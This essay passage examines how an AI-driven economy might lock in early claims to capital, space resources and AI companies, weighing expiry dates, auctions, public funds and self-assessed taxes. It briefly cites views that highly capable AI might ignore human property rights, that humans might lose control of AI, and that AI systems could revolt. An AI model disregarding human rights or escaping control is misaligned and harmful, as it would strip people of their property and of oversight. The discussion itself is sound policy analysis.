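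In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts both the forecast and the tax. He agrees that capital's share of income could rise a long way, perhaps to 70 or 80 per cent. For it to approach 100 per cent, either machines must replace people perfectly at every task or capital must keep growing without limit. Capital will keep growing only if investors earn enough to replace old machines and still get the return they want on their savings. If AI equipment loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine must return more than 33 per cent a year, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes robots better substitutes for workers, but it also raises the return investors need because older robots become obsolete sooner.

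Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying much of the tax. Suppose savers will invest only if they receive 4 per cent after tax. With a 20 per cent tax on their returns, investments must earn 5 per cent before tax. Projects that would earn between 4 and 5 per cent no longer go ahead, so workers have fewer machines and lower wages.

His argument is strongest during the transition, while people still earn wages. Once wages are a negligible part of income, the tax can't reduce them much further, though it still slows growth. His argument also concerns capital that people have to build, whereas a tax on land or orbital positions would not reduce their supply. Trammell and Patel point out, however, that natural resources currently earn only about 5 per cent of world income.

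Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes a more basic objection in *Dos Capital*, that Trammell and Patel assume people will go on owning the capital and others will respect their property without limit. If AI systems could own property, he expects them to earn the best returns and end up with nearly all of it. If they couldn't, he sees little reason for AI systems far more capable than people to respect people's property rights. If voters did keep control, he expects them to redistribute extreme fortunes long before anyone owned a galaxy.

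He also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that such powerful AI would still obey the property laws of 2025. Thompson thinks people would more likely lose control of the AI or, if everything went well, come to think about property very differently.

Revolutionary governments in Russia and China cancelled land titles, which supports these doubts about property. Trammell and Patel describe only what would follow from certain assumptions, so the objections don't refute their reasoning but do make it a poor basis for predicting who will own distant galaxies. The nearer-term claim, that early owners of capital will grow richer relative to everyone else as machines replace workers, needs much weaker assumptions.

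Mowshowitz is also less troubled by the inequality itself. He argues that in a world that rich, a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, and he would happily let somebody else own a galaxy. He worries instead that wealth brings political power, which the owners could use to stop even a small tax.

### Death, revolt and new technology

Owners' dependence on other people helped end some earlier advantages, and advanced AI would probably weaken this force more than the others. Tenants on Prince Edward Island could withhold their rent, and Colonel Mason's soldiers deserted to dig for gold. An owner with robots would need no tenants, and robot guards would not desert for that reason.

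Death could also do less to end early claims. Better medicine might let owners live much longer, and trusts run by AI might stop their heirs from spending the money. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the government and army with the copies. But death seldom ended the rules in the seven cases, since heirs inherited titles and companies outlived their founders. Longer lives would mainly strengthen holder persistence, which has the least historical evidence of any kind of persistence.

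People who live longer also have more time to lose a fortune. If war, bad luck or a new law has a 2 per cent chance of destroying a claim each year, the claim has only a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century. Forethought answers that owners could use each period of security to prepare a longer one. A government that is safe for 10 years might make itself safe for the next 20, then for another 40. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing ten steps, which together cover more than 10,000 years, is about 35 per cent. The argument is weakest in assuming that the risk per year keeps falling, since none of the seven cases shows anything like that.

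In Forethought's most detailed proposal for how this might happen, a government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of the original AI. Whenever the working version changed, officials could reload the original to check whether the new version still had the same goals. Every rule in the seven cases depended on people who could change their minds, as the British government and Congress sometimes did. If engineers could build such an AI and nobody tampered with it, it would enforce rules without depending on such people.

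AI could also make revolt harder. Fear of communism hastened land reform in East Asia, but a ruler with a loyal automated army would have less reason for such fear. Trammell and Patel think ordinary people might keep some power because new technology could also make it easier for them to cause destruction. Mowshowitz sides with the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects such threats to stop working. Even if Trammell and Patel are right, relying on the threat of destruction would be a dangerous way to preserve democracy. The AI systems themselves could also revolt, which could end every human claim at once.

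New technology would probably do more to erode early claims, at least for a while. Uber destroyed most of the value of New York's taxi medallions within a few years, and a century of progress in a decade could do the same to many other privileges. Forethought expects this erosion to stop once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Until then, early claimants would have to guess which resources will still matter.

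Mowshowitz quotes two writers who disagree about how hard that is. Andrew Cote compares today's forecasts to a prediction in 1850 that any country without coal would be poor in two hundred years. The economist Robin Hanson replies that we know far more physics than people did then, including the main sources of usable energy. If Hanson is right, a claim on sunlight or raw matter is much less likely than a taxi medallion to become worthless because of an invention.

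## Allocation rules for an AI-driven transition, judged against the cases

Nobody owns any asteroids yet, so governments can still choose how to allocate them. AI companies, chips and grid connections already have owners, who would resist any new rule that cost them money.

### Waiting, and rules that expire

MacAskill would delay the largest claims. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests that governments could ban the ownership of certain space resources, or require other countries' approval before anyone uses them. The restriction might start only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. He also suggests a clause in new space laws making claims outside the solar system depend on international agreement. He expects little resistance to this clause, presumably because few legislators think it will ever matter.

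80,000 Hours' *Space governance* adds that countries care less about the distant future than humanity as a whole should, so they may give up distant gains to look cooperative. It admits that experience may not support this. The Moon Agreement of 1979 set demanding rules for resources that nobody could yet mine, and the biggest space powers did not join. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since followed the United States in protecting companies' rights to resources they extract in space.

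Haddock's model of settlers who arrive too early is a good argument for waiting only if everyone waits. While the International Seabed Authority was still working on its mining rules, The Metals Company applied to the United States instead. If one powerful country ignores a delay, its companies may get the best sites.

MacAskill also wants major new laws to expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless legislators renew them. Twenty years could be far too long if technology speeds up, so he suggests the period could instead end after a certain amount of computing has been done. Whoever owned most of the computers could then influence when the laws expired.

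An expiry date achieves little if renewal is automatic, as it nearly was for American radio licences. By contrast, Parliament used two successive renewals of the East India Company's charter, which came up every 20 years, to end the Company's trading monopolies. Both times, British merchants who wanted the trade were lobbying against the monopolies.

### Intelsat's interim agreement

MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the satellite consortium that later objected to Tonga's filings. In 1964 the United States had the technology and money to build a global network alone, but it wanted partners because it hoped to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), the United States got a quick agreement on favourable terms by promising to renegotiate later.

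Votes depended on expected use, so the United States started with about 60 per cent of them. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, which guaranteed the United States just over half. Comsat, an American company, managed the system. Major decisions still needed some votes from other members.

The interim agreement had a deadline for talks but no expiry date. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) called for a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, followed by a conference. Members were to aim for a replacement by January 1970, but the old terms would apply until one took effect, which happened in February 1973. If the talks had collapsed, the United States would have kept its majority.

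It gave up a great deal anyway. Intelsat had begun with 11 countries and had some 69 by the time of the conference, according to an interview published by Comsat History. The permanent agreement, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), let no member cast more than 40 per cent of the votes and offered board seats to regional groups of at least five small members, however little they had invested. Comsat lost its role as manager after a transition period.

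The United States had reasons to compromise over Intelsat that a leader in AI might not have. It was trying to win other countries over, and it needed ground stations on their territory. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that the United States depends on its allies even more for AI than it did for satellites. But most of what it gave up was control over decisions, since the interim agreement required any replacement to protect members' investments. Intelsat is therefore weaker evidence that a company would hand back an asteroid after 20 years.

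### Conditions and deposits

Grid operators already make claimants show that they are ready to build, and the ITU makes them launch satellites by certain dates. Such conditions worked better in the gold camps and under the Homestead Act than on Prince Edward Island, where the proprietors had title from the start. For a new resource, the public should probably keep ownership until the claimant has done the required work.

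A refundable deposit would also discourage inflated claims, such as filing for 10,000 satellites to get 1,000. If a company had to deposit $100,000 for each satellite and got the money back only on launch, the extra 9,000 would cost it $900 million. However, deposits favour companies that already have money.

Advanced AI could make use conditions much less effective. A gold miner could work only one hole at a time, but a company with robots that build more robots might put a working machine on every asteroid it could reach. A rule that rewarded use would encourage the company to expand faster. The mining camps also limited the size and number of claims, and in an AI-driven transition those limits may matter more than the work rule.

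### Shares for latecomers

The two-site rule for seabed mining and the ITU's orbital plans reserved places for latecomers, and American courts reserved water for tribes. The latecomers usually lacked the money to use their share, and in the tribes' case others used the water for free.

Charging that user would solve part of the problem. Suppose an agency reserves 20 of 100 sites and rents each out for 5 a year. After 30 years, it will have saved 3,000 plus interest, which could help the latecomers develop their sites. The tenants will have built on the sites by then and will want to stay, so the leases need to end before the latecomers arrive.

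Intelsat's regional board seats were another way to protect latecomers. A small country could use its share of a vote without first building a satellite.

### Auctions and the Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, where companies found oil in 1968. The next year it auctioned drilling leases for about $900 million, several times its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. Many Alaskans thought the state had wasted it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's income from mineral leases and royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

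Alaska first planned to pay each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so the earliest arrivals would have received the most. The US Supreme Court rejected this in 1982. Since then, every eligible resident, including children, has received an equal dividend. It was $1,000 in the first year and reached a record $3,284 in 2022.

The dividend was easier to cut than the fund because the constitution protected the fund's principal, while only ordinary law protected the payout. When oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that dividends depend on an annual vote of the legislature, whatever the formula in the law says. Since 2018, the state has also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, but worth less than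 a third as much after inflation.

Norway spends some of the return on its oil fund through the national budget instead of sending out cheques. The fund is now worth $2.3 trillion, according to *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* (Tom's Hardware).

Auctions work less well when there are few bidders or when bidders know much more than the seller. Only one company bid for the seabed off American Samoa. A leader in AI might have no serious rival in bidding for an asteroid, and might have a much better idea than the seller of what the asteroid was worth.

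A share of later profits would protect the public better than a single payment. If a site has a one in ten chance of being worth 1,000, a government that sells it for 100 gets a fair price but nothing more if the site succeeds. If it keeps a 30 per cent share of the profits, bidders will pay less at the start, but the government can collect up to 300 later.

No government owns the asteroids, so countries would first have to agree on who should receive the money. If the United States ran its own auction, the dividend would probably go to Americans.

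### A stake for everyone

Another approach is to give people part of the companies. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels propose that every citizen own investments, usually through a public fund. They think this would reduce inequality more than a basic income would, because people would share in the growth of wealth. The richest tenth of Americans owned 93 per cent of US shares in 2024.

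They admire Australia's retirement savings scheme, which holds nearly $4.2 trillion. But its contributions come from employees and employers, so the scheme would take in less if AI replaced many workers. As an alternative, they discuss taxing companies that profit from the public's data. Based on 2021 data, a 1 per cent tax in California would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 per resident. They expect it would raise much more today.

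Congress enacted a small version of universal basic capital in July 2025. The government puts $1,000 into a stock-market account for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. At a return of 7 per cent, the government's deposit alone grows to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, while an account whose family adds the maximum every year reaches about $173,000. The gap between children could therefore be very large despite the equal deposits.

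AI companies have also made proposals. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake. The Decoder reports that OpenAI named itself among the firms where the gains might otherwise concentrate. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that in October Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and Elon Musk said he would give every child in America one SpaceX share.

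Politicians have gone further. In June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?* (2026)). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). The US government took a stake of almost 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but gave citizens no shares of their own.

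For every $1 trillion the companies are worth, a 5 per cent stake comes to about $150 per American and a 50 per cent stake to about $1,500. Half of a very successful AI industry could therefore matter a great deal to most households, and much more than 5 per cent of one company.

Giving everyone an equal stake may not keep ownership equal. Many Creek citizens lost their allotted land once Congress let them sell it, and people who need money could sell their AI shares just as quickly. A common fund prevents such sales, but politicians then control the payments, as in Alaska.

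Public ownership could also weaken regulation, because a government that owned half of the AI companies would lose money by restraining them. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation. Sanders's tax also runs into the transitional gains trap. Someone who bought shares at full price last month would lose half of them, while an early investor who had already sold would keep everything.

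### Naming a price and paying tax on it

In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl propose a form of ownership in which owners name a price for their property, pay a yearly tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. They think the best tax rate for most assets is probably between 5 and 10 per cent.

Suppose a holder must name a price for her site, pay 7 per cent of that price in tax each year, and sell to anyone who offers it. If the site is worth 100 to her and she names 100, she pays 7 a year. If she names 60, she saves 2.80 in tax but loses 40 if somebody buys the site, so on average she loses by understating if the chance of a buyer in any year is more than 7 per cent. If she names 150 to keep buyers away, she pays an extra 3.50 every year.

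The tax also captures much of the rent. Suppose the site earns 12 a year and investors want a return of 5 per cent. The site would sell for 240 without the tax but sells for 100 with it, because the owner pays 7 a year in tax and keeps 5. If a new technology doubles the site's income, its price rises to 200 and the tax to 14, whereas under Bengal's fixed tax landlords kept the whole increase.

*Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, 2017) adapted the idea for radio spectrum, with a yearly fee of 10 to 20 per cent of the named price. It also offered a simpler version, in which the FCC would re-auction each licence every three years and treat the current holder as owning 70 per cent of it. If the winning bid was 100, the holder would pay 30 to stay or receive 70 to leave. The FCC instead chose ten-year licences that holders can renew.

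In theory, a licence that loses a little value each year is always better than a permanent one. Weyl and Zhang (2021), in *Depreciating Licenses*, reason that a permanent owner makes every investment that pays, including some that barely do. A small yearly loss discourages only those marginal investments, so it does little harm. It also lowers the price owners ask, so they can sell to people who value the licence considerably more. At higher rates the lost investments matter more. At 7 per cent, an owner in their model would spend at most 93 to add 100 to the licence's value, and the rate discourages investments that take years to pay off even more.

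The legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell thinks Posner and Weyl's scheme is unworkable in its present form because the value of one property depends on others nearby. She also criticises ordinary ownership, and *In Defense of the Fee Simple* treats her as the most forceful critic of it. Her objection to the scheme would also apply to a data centre if somebody could buy its grid connection separately and leave the owner with a useless building. Milgrom and colleagues would let holders set one price for several licences, which helps only if one person owns all the pieces.

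Forced sales would be especially risky if one company became much richer than everyone else. It could buy every site at the named price, and nobody could refuse. If it also had better forecasts, it could buy a site just before other people realised what it was worth. The scheme would therefore need a limit on how much any one buyer could hold, and perhaps exemptions for sites that matter to a country's defence.

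### The case for leaving early claims alone

People invest more when they expect to keep the results, as the Cherokee Nation's fruit trees and Colorado's ditches suggest. Weyl and Zhang cite a similar argument that permanent fishing rights based on past catches may give fishers more reason to look after the stock than auctions do.

Secure claims can also keep the peace. If two countries with automated armies both wanted the same part of the Moon, an unfair boundary both accepted could be much better than a fair one they had to fight over.

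Officials who can reassign property may use that power for their own benefit, as Governor Patterson did on Prince Edward Island. A government could use a review of AI companies' holdings to reward its friends.

These are good reasons for governments to keep their promises, but weaker reasons for promising permanent ownership in the first place. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, the first 20 years of a steady income are worth about three quarters of what the income would be worth if it lasted forever. A buyer who knows the expiry date can allow for it. The main drawback is that the holder has little reason to invest near the end. Depreciating licences avoid this because they never run out. They also give officials less discretion than a renewal hearing would.

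### Rules to adopt before anyone has a claim

In the example above, somebody who had paid 240 for the site would lose 140 if the government then introduced the tax. If the tax applied from the start, nobody would pay 240, so there would be no loss to compensate and no owner with a reason to lobby against it. The same reasoning applies to most of the other options.

| Rule | What happens if governments adopt it late |
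|---|---|
| Delay or limits on size | The largest claims already exist and usually keep their rights |
| Expiry dates | Holders treat the change as confiscation |
| Use conditions | Governments can add them, but often exempt existing claims |
| Shares for latecomers | The best places have gone |
| Auctions | The government must first buy out or remove the occupants |
| Equal stakes | Still possible through taxes, but owners have more to lose and more money to resist |
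| Self-assessed tax | Recent buyers lose much of what they paid |

Delays, limits on size, expiry dates, latecomers' shares and self-assessed taxes therefore need to be in place before rights are allocated. So do auctions, unless the government is willing to buy out existing holders, as the FCC did. Conditions on use and equal stakes can be added later, though waiting has drawbacks.

Early agreement should also be easier because people who do not know whether they will win have some reason to protect the losers. This is less true of space, where the United States and China can already guess that they will be among the winners.

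Announcing a rule can start a race to make claims before it takes effect, as the proposals for the 2027 satellite conference may do. A new rule should therefore cover every claim made after the day its sponsors first propose it, even if agreement takes years.
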